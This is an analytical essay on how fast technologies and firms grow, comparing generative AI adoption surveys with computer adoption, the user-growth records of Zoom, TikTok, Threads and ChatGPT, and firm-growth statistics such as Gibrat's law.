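*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explains why a technology's adoption and its productivity gains can be decades apart. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

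A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts along the ceilings. Belts connected the shafts to each machine. Engineers built such factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power each one needed. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant abandoning a building that still worked, so many waited until the old plant wore out or the firm expanded.

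Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the increase to this change. He was writing to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity, and his account has since become the standard argument for expecting slow gains from AI. The argument is strongest for firms that have expensive equipment or established procedures to replace. A new firm with neither could design its work around the technology from the start.

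### What workers and firms report

The best evidence for comparing generative AI's adoption with that of older technologies comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) copied a question from a 1984 government survey, "Do you [directly] use a computer for your job?", and replaced the computer with generative AI. Their August and November 2024 waves had 5,014 and 5,329 responses. The respondents came from a commercial panel that is not a random sample, so Bick and colleagues weighted them to match the workforce by education, occupation and other characteristics. A separate survey of a different panel gave very similar adoption rates.

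According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of respondents used generative AI for some purpose in August 2026, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. Work use had risen from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, so the August figure is a drop of nearly five percentage points. Chance alone would not usually produce a drop that large in samples of several thousand. Summer holidays are an unlikely explanation, because work use did not dip in August 2025. The panel's membership might have changed, or some people might have stopped using the tools. Later waves should show which is more likely.

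Surveys elsewhere in August 2026 found broadly similar levels of regular use. In the European Central Bank's consumer survey, 44% of employed respondents used AI at work at least weekly and about 18% daily, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports. A Gallup poll of 21,648 American employees found that 32% used it a few times a week or more and 16% daily, according to Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026).

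The US Census Bureau surveys firms instead of workers. It draws on a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and publishes results every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods and services" (quoted in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*). An accountancy firm that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no. The bureau then broadened the question to use in any business function.

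The old question had produced a rate of roughly 10% in September 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), puts the rate at about 18% at the end of 2025. Much of this near-doubling probably came from the new wording, so growth measured within each version of the question is more informative. The rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025 on the old question, and from 18% to 22% over eight months on the new one, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

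Allen compares the 18% with two other results from November 2025. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and in a survey of senior managers, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. TechInformed lists the Federal Reserve's explanations for the differences, including how much use counts as adoption, what respondents know about their own firm and whether they want to look up to date. Firm size also matters a great deal. If one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it but 91% of employees work for an adopter. Perhaps only a third of those employees use it themselves. An AI-run enterprise that sold one licence per company would therefore face a very different market from one that sold a licence to each user.

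Records of actual use avoid some of these problems. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, between January 2024 and March 2026. All of the researchers were employees or paid contractors of OpenAI. Part of the study matched accounts to American public companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the median non-adopter. Larger companies were more likely to adopt but used the product less per employee. Some non-adopters may have been using a competitor's product, which would blur the comparison.

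Chatterji and colleagues examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations six months after each had adopted it. Engineers and technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average firm, so use had spread well beyond technical departments. Early-career workers, who have the least power to reorganise a company, sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, and executives sent fewer than average.

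Chat records are a less reliable guide to what the work is for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared its survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and found a correlation below 0.4 between every pair of sources. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations counted as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Software that classifies conversations by their text alone may label a lawyer who asks for help with a contract as an editor.

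### The case for faster adoption

Appel and colleagues call the speed of AI adoption "unprecedented". They note that electricity took over 30 years to reach farms after reaching cities, and that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. They attribute AI's faster spread to its usefulness, its simplicity and its ability to run on devices and networks people already have.

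Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, report even faster adoption at Middlebury College in Vermont. They surveyed students between December 2024 and February 2025 and found that 82.5% used generative AI for academic work, up from about 39% in autumn 2023 and less than 10% before spring 2023. Just over a quarter of students responded, but a separate student-run survey found a similar rate of 85.2%. Contractor and Reyes contrast this adoption with the S-curves of earlier technologies, but the three figures would also fit a steep S-curve, so they show a difference in speed more clearly than a difference in shape.

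The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that adoption has become faster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to comparisons that count an occasional chatbot user the same as someone who spent thousands of dollars on a computer. They cite an early estimate by Bick and colleagues that workers used generative AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. They argue that, depending on the measure, generative AI could have spread more slowly than the personal computer. Like David, they expect the large gains only after organisations change how they work.

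### Testing the comparison with computers

We can check the first claim against data from the 1984 survey and its successors. In October 1984, 25% of American workers used a computer for their job, and by October 1993 about 47% did. The share using generative AI for their job was 33% in August 2024 and 45% in May 2026. How long each technology took to reach these levels depends on the start date chosen. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, counts from the first mass-market product, using the IBM PC of 1981 for computers and ChatGPT for generative AI.

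Other starting dates are defensible. Apple, Commodore and Tandy all sold ready-made personal computers in 1977, and OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020.

| Starting point | Years to first survey figure | Years to about 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, from ready-made models in 1977 | 7.3 (25% of workers) | 16.3 |
| Computers, from the IBM PC in 1981 | 3.2 (25%) | 12.2 |
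| Generative AI, from GPT-3 access in 2020 | 4.2 (33%) | 5.9 |
| Generative AI, from ChatGPT in 2022 | 1.7 (33%) | 3.5 |

Whether generative AI initially spread faster than computers depends on the starting dates. It looks faster if the count starts with ChatGPT, but counting from GPT-3, it took longer to reach its first survey figure than computers did counting from the IBM PC, although its first figure was higher. Generative AI reached about 45% sooner under every pairing of starting dates, taking between about a fifth and half as long as computers. Harvard University's claim that generative AI reached about 44% in a third of the time falls within this range, although Harvard's own August figure is now below 44%.

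Even 1977 is a late starting date for computers at work, because the 1984 survey counted anyone who used a keyboard connected to a computer. That included office workers at terminals of large mainframes, which companies had been installing since long before the PC. But generative AI also depends on the internet connections, laptops and phones that earlier waves of adoption put in place. Its spread does not look especially fast if the count includes the time needed to build them. The shorter count is more useful to a seller, though, because that equipment is already there.

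Van den Bulte's approach measures the speed between two levels, which avoids the choice. Computer use at work grew by about 2.4 percentage points a year between 1984 and 1993. Generative AI use grew by 6.8 points a year between August 2024 and May 2026, nearly three times as fast. If the August 2026 fall is real, the rate drops to 3.6 points a year, or 1.5 times as fast. The share of workers who use generative AI has therefore grown faster than the share who used computers did, but how much faster depends heavily on one survey wave.

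These calculations use revised data. The first published estimates put the share of workers using generative AI in 2024 at 27%, close to the 25% for computers in 1984. In an October 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues also raised the share of working-age adults who used it for any purpose in late 2024 from nearly 40% to 45%. They still described adoption at work as only about as fast as the PC's, so most of the evidence for faster adoption at work comes from the following two years.

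### Hours of use

The same survey asks how many days in the past week people used generative AI, how long they used it each day, and how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives most of the figures below for the first two dates.

| US workers | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
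|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for work | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | not given |
| Share of all work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the share of hours is far below the share of users. But the hours share rose by about 54% by the second quarter of 2026, while the number of weekly users rose by 39%. Dividing the hours share by weekly users gives roughly 14.5% of working time per user at the start and 16% at the end, the latter being a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from additional users, and a smaller part from heavier use.

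Time saved per weekly user hardly changed, from about 5.7% of working hours in 2024 to 5.6% in 2026, even though the models had improved greatly. The survey question may not capture some of the gain. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that the highest range respondents can choose is "more than 4" hours. A worker whose savings rose from five hours to fifteen would therefore give the same answer both times. People might also use the time to do work they would not otherwise have attempted, which the question doesn't measure.

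Self-reports could exaggerate hours too. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, analysed 443 million working hours at 1,111 organisations, according to Exame. Among employees who used AI tools, 57% spent less than 1% of their hours in them, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Part of the gap between these figures and self-reports could come from people counting the whole hour they spent on a report when the chatbot was open for five minutes. ActivTrak's customers may also differ from the wider workforce.

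This evidence doesn't show that generative AI has spread more slowly than the computer. The government surveys of the 1980s asked whether people used a computer, so Bick and colleagues had to write new questions to measure how long people use AI. A secretary with a word processor in 1984 probably used it for most of the day, so people may well have used computers more heavily at the same stage of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion is plausible, but there are no matching figures on hours of use to test it.

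### Reorganised work

There is less evidence that firms have reorganised around AI than that workers use it. Bick, Blandin and their colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". They show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which they regularly do, and which of those they do with the help of generative AI. Their August 2026 paper uses four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. If firms had rebuilt their work around AI, one would expect most people doing the same task to use it.

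When workers adopt a tool but their employer changes little, the time they save may not raise their output. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and found that generative AI reduced users' working time by 3.8% on average. Users also rated their present output on each task against a level of 100 before they had the tools. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saved time as leisure on the job. However, people can only roughly estimate their own output, and random errors in their estimates would also push the correlation towards zero. Still, an employer whose staff finish early and do nothing more has little reason to pay more for the software.

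Software developers used AI much more heavily early on. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 80 million contributions on GitHub, a site where developers share software. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of the functions (self-contained blocks of code) that American contributors published in the Python language, up from almost none in 2020. When the same developers were compared over time, moving to this level of use was associated with only 2.4% more contributions. The AI tools of that period mostly suggested code to a human programmer. Current systems can work on a software task for hours, so the 30.1% share is out of date and the effect on output may be too.

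Use inside companies has also grown quickly since then. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated seven times as many tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, in March 2026 as in June 2025. Organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025 generated four times as many, which accounts for about half of the total increase. More tokens do not necessarily mean more useful work, since a newer model may write longer answers.

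Use accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers alike. This counts against the view that firms deepen their use mainly by gradually learning how to apply the product, because growth would then have depended on how long each firm had owned it. Chatterji and colleagues infer a cause that affected all customers, possibly better models or new features. Depth of use can therefore increase within months when the product improves, at least among firms that have already bought it.

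Some firms also use AI much more than the average. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) defines "frontier firms" as the top 10% by AI use in each month, and they now generate 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the ratio was 2.6 in January 2026. The top group can change from month to month, and a few companies running AI agents around the clock could raise the figure considerably. Frontier firms also make more use of features that connect agents to company data and repeated procedures, which is closer to rebuilding the factory than to replacing its engine. An AI-run enterprise could grow quickly for a while by selling to these firms, well before most companies had made the same changes.

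## The fastest consumer products: Zoom, TikTok, Threads and ChatGPT

A few consumer products have gained users much faster than hybrid corn or the personal computer did. Zoom, TikTok, Threads and ChatGPT have each held some version of the record for fastest growth, but their headline figures count different things. Zoom's figure counts meeting participants, TikTok's counts monthly users, Threads' counts sign-ups and ChatGPT's counts website visitors.

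### Zoom

Zoom's video-calling service was about seven years old when the Covid-19 pandemic began, so its record is for a sudden rise in use rather than a launch. According to MediaPost's *Zoom Revamps User Numbers Vs. Participants*, its daily participant count rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million on 22 April 2020, a thirtyfold increase in under four months. BNN Bloomberg's *Zoom clarifies it has 300 million ‘participants,’ not users* (2020) reports a 50% rise over the last three weeks of that period, which implies about 200 million at the start of April. Growth therefore averaged about 26% a week until then and 14% a week afterwards.

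Zoom first described the 300 million as daily active users, then changed the wording to "daily meeting participants". CRN's *Zoom Retracts 300 Million Daily Active Users Claim* reports that the company called the mistake "a genuine oversight". A person who joins ten meetings in a day counts as ten participants, and Zoom did not say how many people it was serving. People working from home probably also joined more meetings each, which would make the growth in users smaller than the growth in participants. If the average user went from 1.5 meetings a day to three, a thirtyfold rise in participants would mean a fifteenfold rise in users.

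Revenue rose much less than participation. Zoom's annual reports give these figures:

| Year to the end of January | Revenue | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $623 million | 88% |
| 2021 | $2.65 billion | 326% |
| 2022 | $4.10 billion | 55% |
| 2023 | $4.39 billion | 7% |
| 2024 | $4.53 billion | 3% |

Most new participants paid nothing, because group calls of up to 40 minutes were free. Competitors reacted within weeks and were catching up by the end of April 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom retracts claim of 300M daily active users* (2020). Growth almost stopped once offices and schools reopened, but revenue did not fall. Many of the organisations that had started paying in an emergency therefore seem to have kept their subscriptions.

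### TikTok

TikTok is usually said to have taken nine months to reach 100 million users. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, a 2023 Reuters report, cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower for this figure and counts from the app's "global launch".

TikTok's own numbers suggest that nine months to reach 100 million monthly users is about right, counting from September 2017, when the Chinese company ByteDance released the international app. CnTechPost's *TikTok says it has 100 million monthly active users in US* (2020) lists the monthly user counts that TikTok's lawyers gave a US court that year, including 54.8 million for January 2018 and 271.2 million for December 2018. If the number grew at a steady percentage rate in between, it passed 100 million in about May 2018, eight months after the release.

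The nine-month figure depends heavily on the starting date. ByteDance had launched Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, a year earlier. It also bought Musical.ly, a video app launched in 2014, and moved its users into TikTok in August 2018. Counting from Musical.ly's launch gives almost four years instead of nine months.

The merger with Musical.ly also makes TikTok's growth harder to interpret. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* notes that TikTok's figures include the users it absorbed. Press reports at the time said Musical.ly had about 100 million monthly users, which could account for nearly half of the 216 million that TikTok added during 2018. If TikTok gained them all at once in August, it might also have passed 100 million later than May.

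ByteDance paid for much of the rest through advertising. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that it had spent almost $1 billion advertising TikTok the year before. Dividing that by all 216 million additional users gives about $4.60 each, or $8.60 if 100 million of them came from Musical.ly and are excluded. These are crude averages, since some people who came through an advert soon left and others came without seeing one. A new firm could not easily have copied the campaign without the large revenues that ByteDance already had from its Chinese apps.

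TikTok's download count overstates its reach. The app had 2 billion downloads by April 2020 but only 689 million monthly users that July, and Social Media Today points out that some commentators had treated downloads as monthly users.

| Interval | Monthly users at the end | Growth factor | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2018 | 271 million | 4.9 | 15.6% |
| December 2018 to December 2019 | 508 million | 1.9 | 5.4% |
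| December 2019 to July 2020 | 689 million | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 1 billion | 1.5 | 2.7% |

The company announced the last figure, as NBC Chicago reported. TikTok added more than 180 million users in each of these intervals, but its percentage growth fell by more than four-fifths.

In the United States, however, growth sped up. Monthly users grew by 5% a month from February to October 2019, then by 11% a month until June 2020, when they reached 92 million. The pandemic is the obvious explanation, and it shows that an outside shock can raise the growth rate of a product that is already large.

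### Threads

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released Threads on 5 July 2023 as a rival to Twitter. *Threads lost nearly half of its daily users* reports that it had 100 million users by about 10 July, counting everyone who had signed up. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* explains that anyone with an Instagram account could open a Threads account with one click. Instagram had well over a billion users, so Threads could break the record with sign-ups from fewer than one in ten of them.

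In the Bass model, the adoption of Threads would have a very high coefficient of innovation, p, because Instagram told its users about the app directly and they didn't need to hear of it from a friend who had joined. But a high p doesn't make people keep using an app after they join.

Daily use of Threads soon fell. Similarweb, an analytics firm, estimated that the app had 49 million daily users on Android phones on 7 July and 23.6 million a week later (Fortune, 2023). Sensor Tower estimated a fall from a peak of 44 million daily users to under 8 million by 31 July (Morris, 2023, *Threads traffic continues to spiral, now down 82%*). Similarweb's peak for Android alone is higher than Sensor Tower's for the whole app, but both firms found a steep drop. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had said eight days after launch that Meta expected a peak and a trough, as it had seen with every new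 product.

Threads then recovered slowly. It had more than 400 million monthly users by August 2025, according to PC Press' *Threads dostigao 150 miliona dnevnih korisnika i uvodi globalne oglase*, and over 150 million daily users by October 2025, according to Bose (2025), *Threads tops 150 million daily users*. It got 100 million sign-ups in five days but took more than two years to reach about three times the daily use of its first week. Meta did not show adverts on it worldwide until 2025, and a start-up with no other income would have struggled to survive that long, let alone keep improving the product.

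### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had more than a million registered users by 5 December. The more famous figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023 is an estimate by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, based on Similarweb's web traffic data, as *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reports. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT May Be the Fastest Growing App in History* gives the bank's December estimates as 57 million monthly users and about six million visits a day, compared with 13 million daily visitors in January. Gizmodo asked UBS for the original analysis and OpenAI for comment, but neither had replied by publication.

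Estimates of web traffic can count one person with a phone and a laptop as two visitors, so the number of people may have been lower. The estimates also suggest light use. With 13 million visitors on an average day and 100 million over the month, the average visitor came on four days in January. Many probably came to see what the chatbot could do.

Growth in visits to ChatGPT's website soon stopped. The site had more than 1.5 billion visits in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reached its preliminary peak with traffic down 10% in June*. Verdict reported 1.8 billion in May and 1.6 billion in June. Similarweb's David Carr thought the novelty was wearing off, according to *ChatGPT's explosive growth shows first decline in traffic since launch* (2023). *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025), a ranking by the venture capital firm a16z, shows that visits stayed nearly flat from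 March 2023 to April 2024. They then rose to 2.5 billion in May 2024, and Similarweb's *ChatGPT Continued to Gain Traffic in June* projected 2.9 billion for June.

Part of the plateau could reflect people moving to the mobile app, which OpenAI released in May 2023 and which web traffic figures leave out. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on OpenAI's internal data, found that messages from the earliest group of users also declined somewhat during 2023 and began to grow again only in late 2024. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in February 2024, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited by Contractor and Reyes. Because new people were still trying ChatGPT, a count of sign-ups would have hidden the decline among earlier users.

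OpenAI began publishing weekly user counts in November 2023. The growth factors below use the counts and dates listed in a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

| Interval | Weekly users, start to end | Growth factor | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 million | 2.0 | 8.0% |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 million | 2.0 | 12.2% |
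| February to July 2025 | 400 to 700 million | 1.75 | 11.8% |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 700 to 900 million | 1.3 | 3.7% |
| February to August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 1.1 | 1.8% |
| August to October 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | 1.2 | 9.5% |

After the plateau, ChatGPT's growth accelerated for more than a year, so its path is not a single smooth S-curve. a16z links the largest jumps in 2024 to new models and features, a pattern that resembles the successive product generations Norton and Bass modelled. OpenAI also made ChatGPT easier to try in April 2024 by letting people use it without an account. Chatterji and colleagues identify users without accounts by browser cookies, so one person can appear twice, and they warn that their counts somewhat exceed the number of people. Their figure of over 100 million after one year covers only logged-in users, while the figure of over 700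 million for July 2025 covers all users, so part of the sevenfold rise reflects a wider count.

ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply from mid-2025. It approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which cites stronger competition and users' dislike of the GPT-5 model as causes.

The jump of 200 million in about two months is harder to explain. OpenAI had just removed the limits on text messages for free accounts, as Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports, and students were returning to school. OpenAI may also have changed what it counted. The News in Data notes that in late September the company referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might have included other products. However, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026)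 reports that an OpenAI executive gave the same number for ChatGPT itself on 2 November. The company was still saying "more than 1.2 billion" on 2 December, so the fast growth may have lasted only a few weeks.

### What the cases have in common

| Product | What was counted | Time taken | Price to the user | Existing channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 300 million daily meeting participants, up from 10 million | Under 4 months, about 7 years after release | Free for group calls of up to 40 minutes | Invitations from employers, schools and friends |
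| TikTok | 100 million monthly users | About 9 months from the international release | Free, with adverts | Musical.ly's users, and paid adverts in other apps |
| Threads | 100 million sign-ups | 5 days | Free, at first without adverts | Instagram accounts |
| ChatGPT | 100 million monthly users, estimated from web traffic | 2 months | Free, with an optional $20 monthly plan from February 2023 | No large consumer product of OpenAI's own; news coverage and links on social media |

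All four products were free to try and ran on phones or computers that hundreds of millions of people already owned. None required training. ChatGPT ran in a web browser, and each of the other apps took a minute or two to install. People could start without asking a manager to approve a purchase, although employers and schools chose Zoom for many of its users.

Three of the four also had an outside shock or an existing network behind them. Lockdowns forced people to find a substitute for meeting in person, which helped Zoom, while Instagram gave Threads its accounts and Musical.ly gave TikTok a large group of users. But OpenAI had no audience of comparable size when it released ChatGPT, and no outside event suddenly made people need a chatbot. People and newspapers spread word of it without payment because it was new and surprising. ChatGPT is therefore the best evidence that a company can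 reach about 100 million people within months without a large network of its own, though one case among the thousands of consumer products released in the past two decades can't show how likely this is.

Existing networks have since helped AI products reach even more people. The News in Data finds, based on company figures, that Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months and Gemini in about 41. Both were built into apps and phones that billions of people already used. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users, a stricter measure.

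### Why lists of "time to 100 million users" mislead

Lists of the fastest-growing consumer products usually rank them by how long each took to reach 100 million users, but they count users differently for each product. Threads, which would come first, is ranked by sign-ups; ChatGPT, second, by an outside estimate of monthly visitors; and TikTok, third, by monthly users of an app that absorbed another app. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google and Meta publish monthly counts and OpenAI publishes weekly ones, so their figures are not directly comparable.

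The choice of measure can reverse the order. UBS's estimate has ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in less than a quarter of the time TikTok took. The News in Data compares OpenAI's weekly counts with TikTok's monthly ones and finds TikTok ahead at the same age for about two and a half years. The order can also depend on the number of users chosen as the target. According to a16z, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek took 14 days to reach a million users while ChatGPT took five, but DeepSeek reached ten million in 20 days while ChatGPT took 40.

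User counts can also differ widely by source. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million.

Starting dates also vary between sources. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives Facebook's time to a billion users as six years. The News in Data gives it as 103 months, or more than eight and a half years, counting from February 2004, when only Harvard students could join. Six years would fit a count from September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. PYMNTS writes that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly app users in three years, which is correct only if the count starts with the mobile app's launch in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT itself launched.

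The number of people online has also grown, from about 2 billion in 2010, when Instagram launched, to more than 5 billion in 2022, by the International Telecommunication Union's estimates. A hundred million users was therefore about 5% of the online population for Instagram but only 2% for ChatGPT. In a Bass model with average coefficients from past products, reaching 5% of a market takes 1.3 years and reaching 2% takes 0.6 years, so the larger population alone could have cut the time by a little more than half. Instagram took two and a half years and ChatGPT two months, a fifteenfold difference, so population growth doesn't explain most of the gap. Another part of the explanation is that Instagram worked only on iPhones for its first 18 months, which made its potential market much smaller than the whole internet.

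Finally, the lists include only successful products. They would omit an app that spent as much on advertising as TikTok but stalled at 20 million users, or a chatbot that nobody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how often new products succeed.

### From first contact to payment

Despite these faults, the records show that a company that controls a large network can get 100 million people to open an account in under a week. Even faster launches are probably possible. Meta's apps have an average of 3.64 billion daily users, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), and Meta could show all of them a new button in a single day. An AI-run enterprise that owned such a network, or paid for access to one, could make its product known almost immediately. Without one, it would depend on advertising, like TikTok, or on a product remarkable enough to spread by itself, like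 ChatGPT. Owners of large networks could also refuse to promote a competitor.

Serving so many people may take longer than reaching them. Another Threads account costs Meta very little, but an AI agent uses computing power for every task. Meta released an agent called Muse in the United States and Canada in August 2026, and by October more than 10 million people had set up accounts. About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on a given day, according to KSAT. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Muse would take time to expand worldwide because of its computing needs. He also expected its cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year. If he is right, the delay could be short, but in the meantime Meta can't serve all of its billions of potential users.

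Most users of these products pay nothing. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, so about 6.6% paid. By December the paying total had passed 100 million, about 8% of weekly users. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* notes that OpenAI did not say how many of the paying users were businesses. Over those ten months, paying users grew by about 70% and weekly users by a third. ChatGPT took about two months to reach an estimated 100 million users and four years to reach 100 million paying users, which is still fast for a subscription service.

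User counts are even weaker evidence of dependence, meaning how much people would lose if a product disappeared or doubled its price. Message counts are slightly better. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's users sent more than five times as many messages in July 2025 as a year earlier, and that use per person had risen even among those who joined early, which suggests that the product is more than a novelty. But a person who sends dozens of messages a day can still easily switch to Gemini if ChatGPT starts charging. Zoom's steady revenue after the pandemic is stronger evidence of dependence, because its customers kept paying despite having free alternatives. By then, though, the company was hardly growing.

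## How fast companies grow: base rates and revenue records

Zoom's revenue grew by 326% in the first year of the pandemic and by 3% three years later. Economists estimate how common such growth rates are by analysing the accounts of thousands of companies, including those that stagnated or shrank.

### Gibrat's law

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. If S(t) is the firm's size in year t, and ε is a random growth rate drawn afresh each year, then

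S(t+1) = S(t) × (1 + ε)

Gibrat also assumed that a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in the next, and that firms don't affect each other.

Firms that start out equal can become very unequal through luck alone. Suppose every firm has an equal chance each year of growing by 20% or shrinking by 10%. A firm with $10 million in sales will have $12 million or $9 million a year later, and a firm with $10 billion will have $12 billion or $9 billion. After ten years, about one firm in 1,024 will have had ten good years and grown to 6.2 times its original size, and about as many will have had ten bad years and shrunk to roughly a third.

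Among established companies, average growth seems to depend little on size. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Scaling behavior in economics*, examined all publicly traded US manufacturers from 1974 to 1993 and found no significant relation between a company's size and its average growth. Samples with many new and small firms usually give a different result, because those firms must grow quickly to become efficient enough to survive. Guerzoni, Riso and Vivarelli (2024), in *Was Robert Gibrat right?*, tested Gibrat's law, which states that a firm's growth rate is independent of its size. They rejected it for their full sample but found that it held among the most efficient survivors.

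Gibrat's assumption that a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in the next matters most for long runs of growth. If 5% of firms double their sales in any year and each year is independent, one firm in 3.2 million will double five years running. If 5% double in the first year and a firm that has just doubled has a 50% chance of doubling again, one in 320 will. According to Amaral and colleagues, earlier studies disagreed. One found that fast growth tends to continue, another found no relation between years, and others suggested that fast growth tends to reverse.

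O'Reilly's *Forecasting Growth* reports that few firms sustain exceptional growth beyond five years. MOI Global's *A World of Accelerating Growth* (2022) cites a study of the world's 1,000 most valuable listed companies since 1950. Of those that started with sales below $325 million, 18.1% grew by more than 20% a year for ten years. But a small company had to be unusually promising to rank among the 1,000 most valuable, so the rate for ordinary small firms is probably much lower.

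### A sharp peak and fat tails

Growth rates do not follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Stanley, Amaral and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, studied all publicly traded US manufacturers between 1975 and 1991. Among firms with similar sales, growth rates followed an exponential curve on either side of the average, which looks like a tent when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The formula for this curve, known as the Laplace distribution, is

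p(r) = [1/(√2 σ)] × e^(−√2 |r − r̄| / σ)

Here r is the natural logarithm of next year's sales divided by this year's, so doubling sales (+0.69) and halving them (−0.69) are changes of equal size. The mean of r is r̄, and its standard deviation is σ. The table shows how 10,000 firms would be distributed under each curve.

| Distance from average growth | Normal curve | Tent-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
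| Less than half a standard deviation | 3,829 | 5,069 |
| Half to two standard deviations | 5,716 | 4,340 |
| Two to four standard deviations | 454 | 556 |
| More than four standard deviations | 0.6 | 35 |

Compared with a normal curve, the tent-shaped curve has more firms close to the average, fewer at a moderate distance from it and far more at the extremes. If σ is 0.2 and average growth is zero, the last row covers firms whose sales more than doubled or fell by more than half in a year.

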